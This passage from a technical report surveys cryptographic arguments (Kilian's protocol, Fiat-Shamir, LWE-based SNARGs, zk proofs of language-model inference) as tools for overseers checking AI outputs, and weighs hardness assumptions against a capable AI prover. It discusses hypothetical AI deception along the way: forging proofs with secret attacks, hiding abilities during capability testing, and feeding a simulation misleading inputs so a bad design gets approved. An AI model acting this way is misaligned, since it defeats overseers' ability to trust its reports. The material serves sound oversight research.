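Finding a suitable B is a separate difficulty. The proof builds one by starting with equal probabilities for every combination and correcting them towards the truth whenever A could tell the difference. The number of corrections is limited, which limits the size of B's circuit. But each correction requires knowing the true answers, which would take exponential computation, so nobody can run the procedure. The theorem shows that a good B exists, but training would have to find it. UK AISI suspects that any general construction needs exponential time, and lists proving this or finding a counterexample as an open problem.

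Mathematical claims are especially problematic for stability, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. The paper suggests that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of such claims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In the RSA-2048 example, B could supply a formal proof that the primality test is correct, and V could run the test. That would refute A's claim without anyone finding a factor.

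## Can cryptographic arguments cover every efficient computation?

If an overseer accepts computational soundness, which assumes that the prover can't solve certain hard problems, a single prover can efficiently prove the result of any fully specified polynomial-time program, regardless of the computation's depth or memory use. This doesn't refute the hypothesis that some efficient computations have no efficient interactive proof, but the overseer can still check those computations under this assumption.

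The memory barrier doesn't apply to these protocols. It relies on a search that computes the best possible prover's chance of convincing V. In an argument, a prover with unlimited computing power may be able to convince V of anything, so that chance doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, notes the apparent paradox that provers with limited power can prove more than provers with unlimited power. This is possible because V can accept evidence that only an unlimited prover could forge.

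Cryptographers turned to arguments partly because many of them expect the hypothesis to be true. According to Kalai's *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (2018), it is widely believed that no statistically sound single-prover protocol can make every computation much faster to check than to run. She bases this on the belief about time and memory that Williams has since disproved for multitape machines.

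### Hash trees

Refereed delegation uses hashes to commit a server to a text that the client hasn't read. A hash might be only 256 bits long, so many texts must have the same hash. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find two texts with the same hash in a reasonable time. For a 256-bit function with no special weakness, finding them takes about 2^128 attempts.

A prover could commit to a long text by sending its hash, but V would then need the whole text to check any part of it. A hash tree, invented by Ralph Merkle, avoids this. To commit to the first eight numbers of the squaring example (3, 10, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77 and 30), the prover hashes them in pairs, then hashes the four results in pairs, then hashes the last two together. The prover sends only this final hash, called the root.

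To open the fourth number later, the prover sends 2, its neighbour 1, the hash of the pair 3 and 10, and the hash that covers the last four numbers. V hashes 1 with 2, hashes the result with the hash of the first pair, hashes that with the hash of the last four, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Opening one of eight numbers therefore takes three hashes, and opening one of 2^40 takes 40.

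Suppose the prover could open the fourth number as both 2 and 16. The two calculations would start from different numbers and end at the same root, so at some level the hash function would give the same output for two different inputs, which is called a collision. As long as the prover can't find a collision, the root fixes every number in the text.

### An encoding that exposes one wrong step

The prover commits to a probabilistically checkable proof, in which any false claim leaves errors almost everywhere. If the prover committed to the plain record of the computation instead, V would be unlikely to find one wrong step among 2^40.

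A small example shows one way to build such an encoding. A program starts from 3 and eight times squares its number and adds 1, this time modulo the prime 1,601. The prover finds the polynomial R of degree at most 8 that gives the starting number at t = 0, the next number at t = 1, and so on up to t = 8. Now consider

> C(t) = R(t + 1) − R(t)² − 1.

If every step is correct, C is 0 at t = 0, 1, …, 7. A polynomial with these zeros is a multiple of Z(t) = t(t − 1)(t − 2)…(t − 7), so C(t) = Q(t) × Z(t) for some polynomial Q of degree at most 8. The prover writes out R and Q at all 1,601 points. V picks a random t, reads R(t), R(t + 1) and Q(t), and checks the equation.

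If even one step is wrong, C is nonzero at that step while Z is 0, so no Q can make the two sides equal as polynomials. Both sides have degree at most 16, so they agree at no more than 16 of the 1,601 points, and V detects the error 99% of the time.

V must also test that the two tables contain the values of low-degree polynomials. Without this test, the prover could calculate C(t)/Z(t) separately at almost every point and write the results into the table for Q, and the equation would nearly always hold. For long records, the prover adds further tables that let V run this test by reading only a few entries. Similar equations check the first and last numbers. For a program with a large memory, they also check that each value the program reads is the last one it wrote at that address.

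According to Kalai, any record of a T-step computation can be encoded in a proof whose length is polynomial in T, so that a verifier who reads only three bits of the proof has a constant chance of catching a false claim.

### Kilian's protocol

V can't read the whole encoded proof, because it is longer than the computation. If V simply asked for the bits it wanted, the prover could make them up to fit. Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, solved this by combining the encoding with a hash tree. The protocol has four messages:

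1. V picks a hash function at random from a suitable family and tells the prover which one it is.
2. The prover runs the program, writes the encoded proof, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root.
3. V sends random bits, which determine the places that V will read.
4. The prover opens those places. V checks each opening against the root, then checks that the values pass the test.

V picks the function in step 1 because every fixed hash function has collisions, and a cheating prover might have one stored in its program.

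Suppose that in the sequential example the encoded proof is 2^50 bits long, about 1,000 times the number of steps, and that each test reads three bits and misses a false claim half the time. For forty tests, the prover opens 120 places in the proof. With 256-bit hashes, each opening takes 50 hashes, so the prover sends about 1.5 million bits, or 190 kilobytes. V computes about 6,000 hashes and reads the 2^20-bit input. V's work no longer depends on depth or memory, so it is the same for the shallow and low-memory variants, which have the same n and T.

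The honest prover's time is polynomial in T, and in the best constructions it is T times a power of log T. For the sequential example, that might be 2^50 or 2^55 steps. A cheating prover would need about 2^128 attempts to find a collision, and V can widen this gap by choosing a longer hash. Micali describes this as using a much harder problem to keep a prover honest about the original one.

Barak and Goldreich showed in *Universal Arguments and their Applications* that ordinary collision resistance is enough for a single protocol of this kind to cover every polynomial-time program. V's running time is bounded by one fixed polynomial in the length of the program, the length of the input and log T. They add that computational soundness seems unavoidable here, because a statistically sound protocol would let a machine answer all these questions using memory bounded by one fixed polynomial.

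### Turning a successful cheat into a collision

Soundness rests on a reduction, which is a method for turning any prover that cheats successfully into a program that finds collisions. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, give the most precise version so far:

1. Run the cheating prover until it sends a root, and save its state.
2. Send it random bits, and write down every value that it opens correctly.
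3. Restore the saved state and repeat with new random bits, many times over.

If the prover opens the same place to different values in two runs, the two openings reveal a collision. If that never happens, all the opened values fit into one table, which the prover in effect committed to when it sent the root. Because the claim is false, any table fails V's test nearly every time. The prover can't do much better than its table, so it also fails nearly every time.

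Using the protocol doesn't require this procedure. V never rewinds the prover, unlike the verifier in the protocol of Guan and colleagues. The reduction only shows that if a fast cheating prover existed, so would a fairly fast collision finder.

"Fairly fast" has a cost, because the procedure has to rerun the prover often enough to fill in a table of ℓ places. If the cheating prover takes t steps, the probability that V accepts a false claim is at most the sum of three terms, leaving out constants:

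> (the chance that a false encoded proof passes) + (the chance of finding a collision in (ℓ/ε) × t steps) + ε.

The analysis can use any ε. With the best possible λ-bit hash, the best choice of ε makes the last two terms add up to about ℓ^(2/3) × (t²/2^λ)^(1/3). If ℓ is 2^50 and a cheating prover takes 2^60 steps, a 256-bit hash gives a bound of about 2^−12, or one in 4,000, and a 512-bit hash gives about 2^−97. If the analysis instead treats the hash as a random function, the 256-bit bound is 2^−136.

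No known attack succeeds once in 4,000 attempts, so the weakness is in what cryptographers can prove. It may be hard to fix, because the same paper shows that a much better bound would also improve the security analysis of Schnorr's identification scheme, a simpler protocol that researchers have studied since 1989. An overseer who wants the proven guarantee can use longer hashes, which roughly doubles the length of the openings.

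### One message instead of four

In Kilian's protocol, V has to be present, and anyone else who relies on the result must trust that V chose its random bits honestly. An overseer might prefer a proof that an AI system could attach to its report for anyone to check later. Micali constructs such a proof with a method of Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, in which the prover hashes the root and uses the hash in place of V's random bits.

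The prover must build the tree before learning which places V will read. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could write suitable values at just those places and always succeed. When the places come from the root, changing any value changes the root and so gives a new, unpredictable set of places.

A dishonest prover can still try one root after another until it gets a set of places where its false claim passes the tests. With k tests that each miss a false claim half the time, this takes about 2^k attempts. Forty tests are enough when V is present and would notice repeated failures, but a prover working alone could make a trillion attempts in private. With 128 tests, a prover that tries 2^60 roots has about a 2^−68 chance of success, and the proof in the sequential example is about five million bits long, or 600 kilobytes.

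Some false claims therefore have proofs that V would accept, and V relies on the prover being unable to find one. Micali proves that the prover can't find one if the hash function behaves like a random oracle. No real function is a random oracle, and Kalai notes that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every short hash function that could replace it. Much of the later research has been on constructing short proofs under more standard assumptions.

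### Encrypted questions

One approach uses a single prover to simulate several isolated copies. Classical protocols with several provers can check any computation of T steps by asking each prover one short question, as long as the provers can't communicate. A single prover could answer every question if V encrypted each one with a separate key. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the prover compute on encrypted data, so it can produce an encrypted answer to each question without learning the question.

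A prover might gain by seeing all the encrypted questions together, even if it can't break the encryption. Its answer to one question can't reveal anything about another, but the answers can still depend on each other. Suppose that two provers each receive a 0 or a 1 and each reply with a 0 or a 1. They win if their replies are equal, except that when both receive a 1, their replies must differ. Isolated provers can satisfy at most three of the four cases. Now suppose that the first reply is chosen by a coin toss and the second is whichever reply wins. Each reply on its own is a fair coin toss whatever the questions are, so it reveals nothing about the other prover's question, yet the provers always win.

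Physicists call strategies like this no-signalling, and encryption doesn't rule them out. Researchers have built a multi-prover protocol and an encryption scheme that are each secure on their own but become insecure when V combines them this way. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) avoids this problem with a multi-prover protocol that remains sound against no-signalling strategies and works for every computation of T steps. The resulting argument has one message from V and one reply. The prover runs in time polynomial in T, and the verifier runs in time n times a power of log T. The argument needs a way to look up a database entry without revealing which entry, even to attackers who run for somewhat longer than polynomial time.

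The drawback is that only someone with the secret keys can check the answers. A company could check its own AI this way, but a regulator would need to send its own encrypted questions.

### Arguments from learning with errors

*SNARGs for P from LWE* (Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, 2021) removed this drawback. It constructs a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), a short proof sent in a single message, for all deterministic polynomial-time computations. Anyone can check the proof, and its security follows from one standard assumption about the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

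In this problem, someone picks a secret list of numbers and gives out clues about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and 20, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. One clue might be the value of 14 times the first number plus 33 times the second, which is 51. The person adds a small random error to each clue, so this one might read 52. Without the errors, two clues would usually be enough to solve for the secret. With them, the usual way of solving equations fails, because it multiplies the clues by large numbers and the errors grow until they hide the answer. Anyone could still find two numbers by trying all 10,201 possibilities, but real schemes use secrets of hundreds of numbers or more. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the secret, or even distinguish the clues from random numbers.

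LWE helps because it can provide an actual hash function to use in place of a random oracle in the Fiat-Shamir method. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin explain what such a function needs in *Non-Interactive Batch Arguments and more*. Given a false claim and the prover's first message, a reply from V is bad if the prover could then give an answer that convinces V. In the shallow-circuit example, the bad reply is the one point, out of 101, where the prover's false line crosses the true line, because the prover can escape detection at that step only if V picks that point. The hash function must make it infeasible to find a first message whose hash is a bad reply to it. Such functions exist under LWE if a polynomial-time program can compute the bad replies.

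This method doesn't work for Kilian's protocol because, for any root, a prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and open every place as it liked, so every reply is bad. It suits statistically sound proofs, where few replies are bad. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues, in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, applied it to interactive proofs like the shallow-circuit protocol. But V's time still grew with the depth, so V would save no time on the sequential example.

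Choudhuri and colleagues instead split the computation into single steps, as Reingold and colleagues do, and prove them all as a batch. Statement i is that step i leads correctly from one configuration to the next. For a program with a large memory, the prover replaces each configuration with a short hash and supplies only the memory entries the step reads or writes. The statements differ only in the number i, so V doesn't have to read them one by one.

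The security proof relies on generating the public random string so that the prover's commitment is statistically binding at one position, and nobody can tell which. No collision exists at that position, so few replies are bad and the hash function can avoid them. If a prover could cheat at some step, it could also cheat when the hidden position was that step, because otherwise its behaviour would reveal the position.

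The table compares these arguments for a computation with T steps and depth D.

| Argument | Messages | Who can check it | Verifier time | Security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian | 4 | the verifier who took part | n·polylog(T) | collision-resistant hashing |
| Micali | 1 | anyone | n·polylog(T) | a hash that acts like a random oracle |
| Kalai, Raz and Rothblum | 2 | whoever holds the secret keys | n·polylog(T) | private database lookup, in a strong form |
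| Jawale and colleagues | 1 | anyone | (D + n)·polylog(T) | LWE, in a strong form |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | 1 | anyone | polylog(T), plus reading the input | LWE |

In every case the honest prover runs in time polynomial in T. For the sequential example, log T is only 40, so if we ignore factors that depend on key length, V in the last row spends most of its time reading the 2^20-bit input. Those factors can be large, and LWE-based constructions are mainly of theoretical interest so far.

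*SNARGs for P from Sub-exponential DDH and QR* (Hulett, Jawale and colleagues, 2022) builds arguments for all polynomial-time computations without assuming LWE. It relies instead on the hardness of two older problems, one about discrete logarithms and one about recognising squares modulo a product of two primes. The verifier is slightly slower, taking n times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of T. An attack on LWE would therefore not break all single-prover arguments. How well any of these assumptions would hold against a very capable AI is a separate question.

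### What it costs to prove a run of a language model

Engineers have built arguments for real neural networks, usually from faster, more specialised components. One system, zkLLM, combines sum-check with cryptographic commitments to the model's weights, so V doesn't have to read billions of weights, which was a large part of its work in the shallow-circuit protocol. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge, which means the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

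*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The prover took 388 seconds, V took 2.36 seconds, and the proof was 183 kilobytes. For the 13-billion-weight version, *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for one pass through the model, plus 986 seconds to make the commitments. It also cites about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-weight model using a general-purpose compiler that turns models into proofs.

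An ordinary pass over 2,000 tokens with the smaller model takes about 3 × 10^13 operations, which a modern data-centre chip can do in under a second. If the 388-second proof covered a text of about that length, proving the pass took on the order of 1,000 times as long as running it. V's 2.36 seconds is also longer than the pass itself would take on such a chip. For a model of this size, the proof is therefore most useful to an overseer who has no suitable chip or is not allowed to see the weights.

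*DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the larger model would take 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proofs, and concludes that current methods are impractical. That estimate is probably far too high for a well-designed system, because it multiplies the time for one pass by 2,000. The prover can commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment. If the model chooses its tokens by a fixed rule, one pass over the finished text can check every token in parallel. The total time would then be closer to minutes or hours than to weeks, though still too long for routine use.

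More processors can shorten the wait for a proof, but they don't reduce the total computation. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer. The prover runs the model, publishes a hash of the numbers that pass between each pair of layers, and then proves all the layers at the same time. With enough processors, the wait is the time to run the model plus the time to prove the slowest layer. The proofs are about 7 kilobytes per layer for networks up to 768 numbers wide, a small width for a language model.

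Proofs of training are harder to produce because training repeats similar operations a vast number of times. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on 512-token texts, then adding up the times for the number of operations a full model needs. The same configuration ran up to 70 times slower when other users were active on the machine, so proving times from different papers are only roughly comparable.

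A much faster method gives up the cryptographic guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the prover commits to all the network's internal numbers with a hash tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens the numbers along a path through the network. V needs about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 1.7 megabytes, or roughly twice that if V doesn't have the weights. The protocol's security depends on an assumption about how the internal numbers of different runs differ, which the paper calls separability and supports with experiments. The protocol may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, since nearly all the numbers would change. A capable AI that altered only a few numbers would be harder to catch, for the same reason that V is unlikely to find a single false gate by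 following one random path through a circuit.

The computation needed to produce proofs doesn't alone rule out using them for a few important results. At the low end of Arun and colleagues' estimate, proving a program takes 10,000 times as many steps as running it. Proving the sequential example would then take about 10^16 steps, or a hundredth of a second on the largest supercomputers.

### What the proof certifies

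An argument shows that a program, given a particular input, produces a certain output. If an AI agent attaches one to its report on the bridge simulation, the overseer can be confident that the simulation ran for a trillion steps and that the design survived in it. The overseer still doesn't know whether the simulation models metal fatigue correctly or whether the agent entered realistic traffic loads. An agent that wants a bad design approved could run the simulation correctly but enter unrealistically light loads.

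Proofs about language models are limited in the same way. V can confirm that the approved model wrote the answer by comparing the commitment to the weights with the one the developer published, as in *NanoZK*. This protects against a substituted model or an altered transcript. But the proof doesn't show that the answer is true, so a deceptive answer from the approved model would also pass.

Even with a cryptographic argument, someone must specify the computation, and the limits on checking computations that consult people still apply. An argument is therefore most valuable when the overseer already has a program whose output would settle the question but lacks the computing power to run it. Such a program might test software against a detailed specification, search a design for known kinds of failure, or rerun the statistics in a scientific paper from the raw data. The AI can run the program,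 and the overseer can trust the result as far as they trust the program and its input.

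## How safe is a hardness assumption against a powerful AI prover?

A cryptographic argument protects an overseer only if the AI can't solve certain mathematical problems. The potential attacker is the AI that the overseer is checking, whereas most cryptography guards against outsiders such as thieves or spy agencies. AI models have recently found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. No published attack would let an AI cheat in Kilian's interactive protocol with a good modern hash function, but an AI might know of an unpublished one.

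### What "bounded" means for a real AI

The guarantees of debate and of statistically sound proofs don't depend on what the cheating side knows. In the shallow-circuit protocol, for instance, no discovery can make two different polynomials agree at more than a few points. Arguments lack this protection. A prover that could find hash collisions at will could make Kilian's verifier accept any claim, and the verifier couldn't detect the forgery because a forged proof passes the same checks as an honest one.

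A real AI cannot get around the polynomial-time limit on cheating provers just by doing more computation. Finding a collision in a good 256-bit hash function by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, which would keep a machine making 10^18 attempts a second busy for about ten trillion years. An AI could cheat only if it knew a much faster method. Nobody has proved that no such method exists. Any proof would also have to show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time program could find anything that is quick to check, including collisions.

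So the guarantee depends less on how much computing power the AI has than on what it has discovered. An overseer can estimate computing power from the chips the AI uses, but has no comparable way to measure discoveries. A developer can test its models on cryptographic problems, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but the results would be falsely reassuring if a model hid its ability, as in exploration hacking.

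### More hardware or a better algorithm

Cryptographers adjust the strength of a scheme with a security parameter λ, such as the length of a hash in bits. Honest parties' work grows slowly with λ, while the work of the best known attack should grow exponentially. The table shows how different advances would affect a hash function for which finding a collision now takes 2^(λ/2) attempts. The faster algorithms are hypothetical, and the figures ignore constants.

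| Attacker's advance | Cost of an attack at λ = 256 | λ that brings the cost back to 2^128 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2^128 | 256 |
| 1,000 times more hardware | equivalent to 2^118 | 276 |
| algorithm taking 2^√λ steps | 2^16 | 16,384 |
| algorithm taking λ^(log λ) steps | 2^64 | about 2,500 |
| algorithm taking λ^3 steps | 2^24 | about 7 trillion |

Twenty extra bits of hash length offset a thousandfold increase in hardware. Against a polynomial-time algorithm, no usable length is enough, because the honest parties would have to handle hashes trillions of bits long. Comparing growth rates can also give the wrong answer at a fixed size. The function λ^(log λ) eventually grows more slowly than 2^√λ, but at λ = 256 it is 2^48 times larger.

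Longer keys can also protect against some algorithmic advances. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents found two more efficient attacks on an old key length, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. But the people choosing the key length have to know about the attack. Hardware usually improves gradually and in public, whereas an AI could find an algorithm quickly and keep it secret.

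### Forging a proof without breaking the hash

An AI may not need to break the underlying assumption. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) got a verifier to accept proofs of false claims in a non-interactive version of the shallow-circuit protocol that engineers had used in practice. The attack works for every hash function, including one whose collisions nobody can find, so a longer hash doesn't help.

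The non-interactive form uses the Fiat-Shamir method, so a hash picks the points at which V checks the prover's polynomials. But a hash function is a program, and the circuit that the prover is making claims about can contain it. Such a circuit can calculate which point the hash will pick and give an output that differs from the claimed one but matches it at that point. V's check at that point then doesn't detect the false claim.

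In the main version, the attacker chooses the circuit after learning which hash function V will use. Other versions use a circuit that doesn't depend on the hash function, but need either a very deep circuit or extra assumptions. The interactive protocol is safe from these attacks because V tosses its coins only after the prover has committed itself. The arguments of Jawale and colleagues and of Choudhuri and colleagues are also safe, because their security proofs cover the actual hash function instead of an imaginary random one.

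Before 2025, the known failures of Fiat-Shamir all involved protocols that someone had designed to fail. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the setting of the 2025 attack only slightly less weird and says attacks on real systems are not expected to follow. That is less reassuring when the AI writes the circuit than when an ordinary engineer does. Khovratovich and colleagues also show that for any circuit and any output an attacker wants, there is another circuit that computes the same function but has an accepting proof of that output. An overseer could test the AI's program on millions of inputs, find no mistakes, and still accept a forged proof of a wrong output.

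The way the attack works suggests some defences. The overseer can block the main version by writing the program, or by fixing its exact code before choosing the hash function. The proof system can use a hash function that is too complex for any circuit it accepts to compute. If V can take part, it can avoid the problem entirely by supplying real random numbers.

A general proof that the non-interactive method is safe seems out of reach. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* shows that for many well-studied protocols, the standard kind of security proof cannot derive Fiat-Shamir's soundness from any assumption that an experiment could refute. A similar result covers some versions of Micali's one-message proofs. Neither result implies that an attack exists, but confidence in these protocols has to come from failed attempts to break them.

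AI systems are already good at finding flaws of this general kind. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for mistakes in published cryptographic designs, then reviewed the findings themselves. Eight designs failed, and the fault in each was in what the designers had built on top of the hardness assumption. One was a commitment scheme in which a commitment could be opened to any message, which would let a prover choose its transcript after hearing V's questions.

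### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. The October algorithms beat that bound for every c. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that followed a month later. But the algorithms still take far more than polynomial time, so they don't refute any of the hardness assumptions behind the arguments.

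*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with heavy prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses a bound of 2^(m/√log m) steps, ignoring constants, on the new method's running time for a problem laid out as a network with m connections. An attacker could lay out the search for a hash collision this way, but the network would need at least one connection for each gate in the hash function. A circuit for a standard 256-bit hash has more than 100,000 gates, for which the formula gives about 2^24,500 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying random inputs. If the number of gates grows in proportion to the hash's length, the new method becomes faster only for hashes longer than about 2^600,000 bits.

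Jawale and colleagues use a strong form of the LWE assumption, which says that no attacker can solve LWE in 2^(n^ε) steps, for some small constant ε. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/√log n) steps does not break even this assumption, because it is much slower than 2^(n^ε).

The refutation does bear on some of the problems that cryptography uses:

- **Elliptic curves.** The standard general attacks take about 2^(n/2) steps for an n-bit curve. According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for ordinary computers in late October.
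- **Factoring.** Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, proves that a program without random choices can factor an n-bit number in at most C·2^(n/k) steps, for any k, where C depends on k. Faster methods already existed in practice, but they use randomness or lack a complete proof of their speed.
- **Structured lattices.** Smart's note derives an attack on a structured version of LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. It concludes that the sizes at which the method would win are astronomical.

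None of these threatens a check in use today. The refutation is still a reason for caution about such assumptions, because the evidence for them is largely that experts have tried and failed to find a faster algorithm.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

The arguments from LWE use an unstructured problem, in which every clue about the secret has its own random multipliers. Structured versions save space by reusing multipliers. One common method shifts one list of multipliers by one place for each new clue and flips the sign of any number that wraps around. For a secret of 256 numbers, 256 clues need 256 multipliers instead of 65,536. The pattern makes schemes faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

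On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does use it. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), the company found it with unreleased Claude models. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, had seen drafts two weeks earlier. For lattices made of k structured pieces of size n, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(log n), with a further factor in the exponent that depends on k. For fixed k, that is far below the exponential time cryptographers had expected.

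The attack is impractical at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US post-quantum standards built on structured lattices. The attack's advantage appears as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding pieces. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson, who therefore thinks the practical effect may depend on whether someone can reduce the computation the attack needs for extra pieces. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

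Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this, together with other results in the same release that strengthen the theory of unstructured lattices, meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. This mildly supports the argument of Choudhuri and colleagues.

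An earlier paper, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), qualifies this slightly. Its algorithm solves unstructured LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, for certain combinations of error size and modulus. At n = 1,000, ln ln n is only about 2. The result doesn't cover the case where both the errors and the modulus are fixed powers of n, so a designer can choose parameters outside its range.

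### Weaknesses that nobody will describe

Other findings from the same period may matter more. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic schemes that internet security depends on. These flaws are mathematical and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and did not name any algorithm in the statement.

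The NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US offices had referred to the discoveries in a joint statement three days earlier, saying they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official confirmed the discovery is new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms.

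In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one widely used 256-bit elliptic curve is broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Valsorda bases this on a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators of classified systems to look for. The list includes most elliptic curves and pairing-based cryptography, which many short practical arguments use. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm can be on the list without being insecure.

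The statement about post-quantum standards offers a hint about hashing. ML-DSA signs a hash of each message, so anyone who could find collisions in that hash function could move a signature from one message to another. If the weaknesses really don't affect ML-DSA, they probably don't include collisions in the SHA-3 functions it uses. NIST (2026), the US standards body, says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's reported results, though it doesn't mention the secret ones.

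The table sets these findings against the assumptions that arguments need. Everything in the last column is inference.

| Assumption | Arguments that use it | Published findings | What seems likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-resistant hashing | Kilian | no attack in the 2026 releases | the secret weaknesses lie elsewhere |
| A hash that acts like a random oracle | Micali, and the non-interactive shallow-circuit protocol | Khovratovich and colleagues forged proofs in the shallow-circuit version | other Fiat-Shamir systems may have similar gaps |
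| Unstructured lattices | Jawale and colleagues, Choudhuri and colleagues | slight speed-up by Hu for some parameters | the secret weaknesses lie elsewhere, since even structured standards escape them |
| Structured lattices | fast versions of encrypted-question arguments | quantum attack, useless at current sizes | the attack will improve, perhaps not enough to matter |
| Number-theoretic groups | Hulett and colleagues, and many practical systems | subexponential algorithm for elliptic curves, with no known practical use | the secret weaknesses are here |

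For an overseer, the secrecy matters as much as the mathematics, because a regulator who relied on an elliptic-curve argument this autumn might have been checking a model that could forge one, with no public sign of trouble. The developer might have known this and been unable to say so.

### Limiting the damage

An interactive check has an advantage over most uses of cryptography because it only has to resist attacks while it runs. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so encryption may need to resist decades of new attacks. If V properly checks a claim this year and someone learns to find collisions next year, that discovery won't make the claim false.

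V can also limit how long the prover has to attack. In Kilian's protocol, the prover can't start searching for collisions until V picks the hash function. If V then allows one hour, a machine that makes 10^18 attempts per second can make about 2^72 attempts. With the best known method, its chance of finding a collision in a 256-bit hash is below 2^−110. The time limit also removes most of the threat from quantum attacks, since a prover can't run them unless it has a large quantum computer during the session.

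A stored proof loses this protection. Someone who reads an AI's report in five years can't tell whether the AI made the attached proof before or after an attack became available, unless a trusted party recorded the date. A time limit also doesn't help if the AI already has a fast, secret attack when the session begins, because it only protects against attacks discovered later.

Relying only on hashing reduces that second risk. Kilian's protocol doesn't need any particular hash function, so an overseer can replace one that looks weak. Modern hash functions also lack the algebraic structure that Anthropic's algorithm exploits in lattices. New algorithms could still break them, though. Researchers published collisions for two hash functions that had been widely used, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. Partial attacks had appeared years before each collision, which gave users time to switch to other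 functions, but an AI that found its own attack would have no reason to publish partial results.

An overseer can also combine schemes so that a cheating prover has to break all of them. For hashing, V can simply join the outputs of two different functions, since any collision in the combined hash is a collision in both. This makes the openings about twice as long. V can also demand separate arguments for the same claim, perhaps one based on hashing and one on unstructured lattices, and accept only if both pass. The honest prover then has to do the work of producing both. CIRG recommends hybrids of this kind for encryption and signatures, along with systems that let users replace a broken scheme quickly.

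Combining schemes helps more if they would fail independently. If an AI had a 1 in 10 chance of secretly knowing how to break each of three schemes, independent failures would let it cheat with probability 1 in 1,000. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that failures may not be independent, because within a month the same method had produced new algorithms for elliptic curves, factoring and structured lattices. Those algorithms are too slow to use, but a faster general method could break several assumptions at once. A practical algorithm for every problem in NP would break every scheme the overseer combined, but it would not make cheating any easier in statistically sound proofs.
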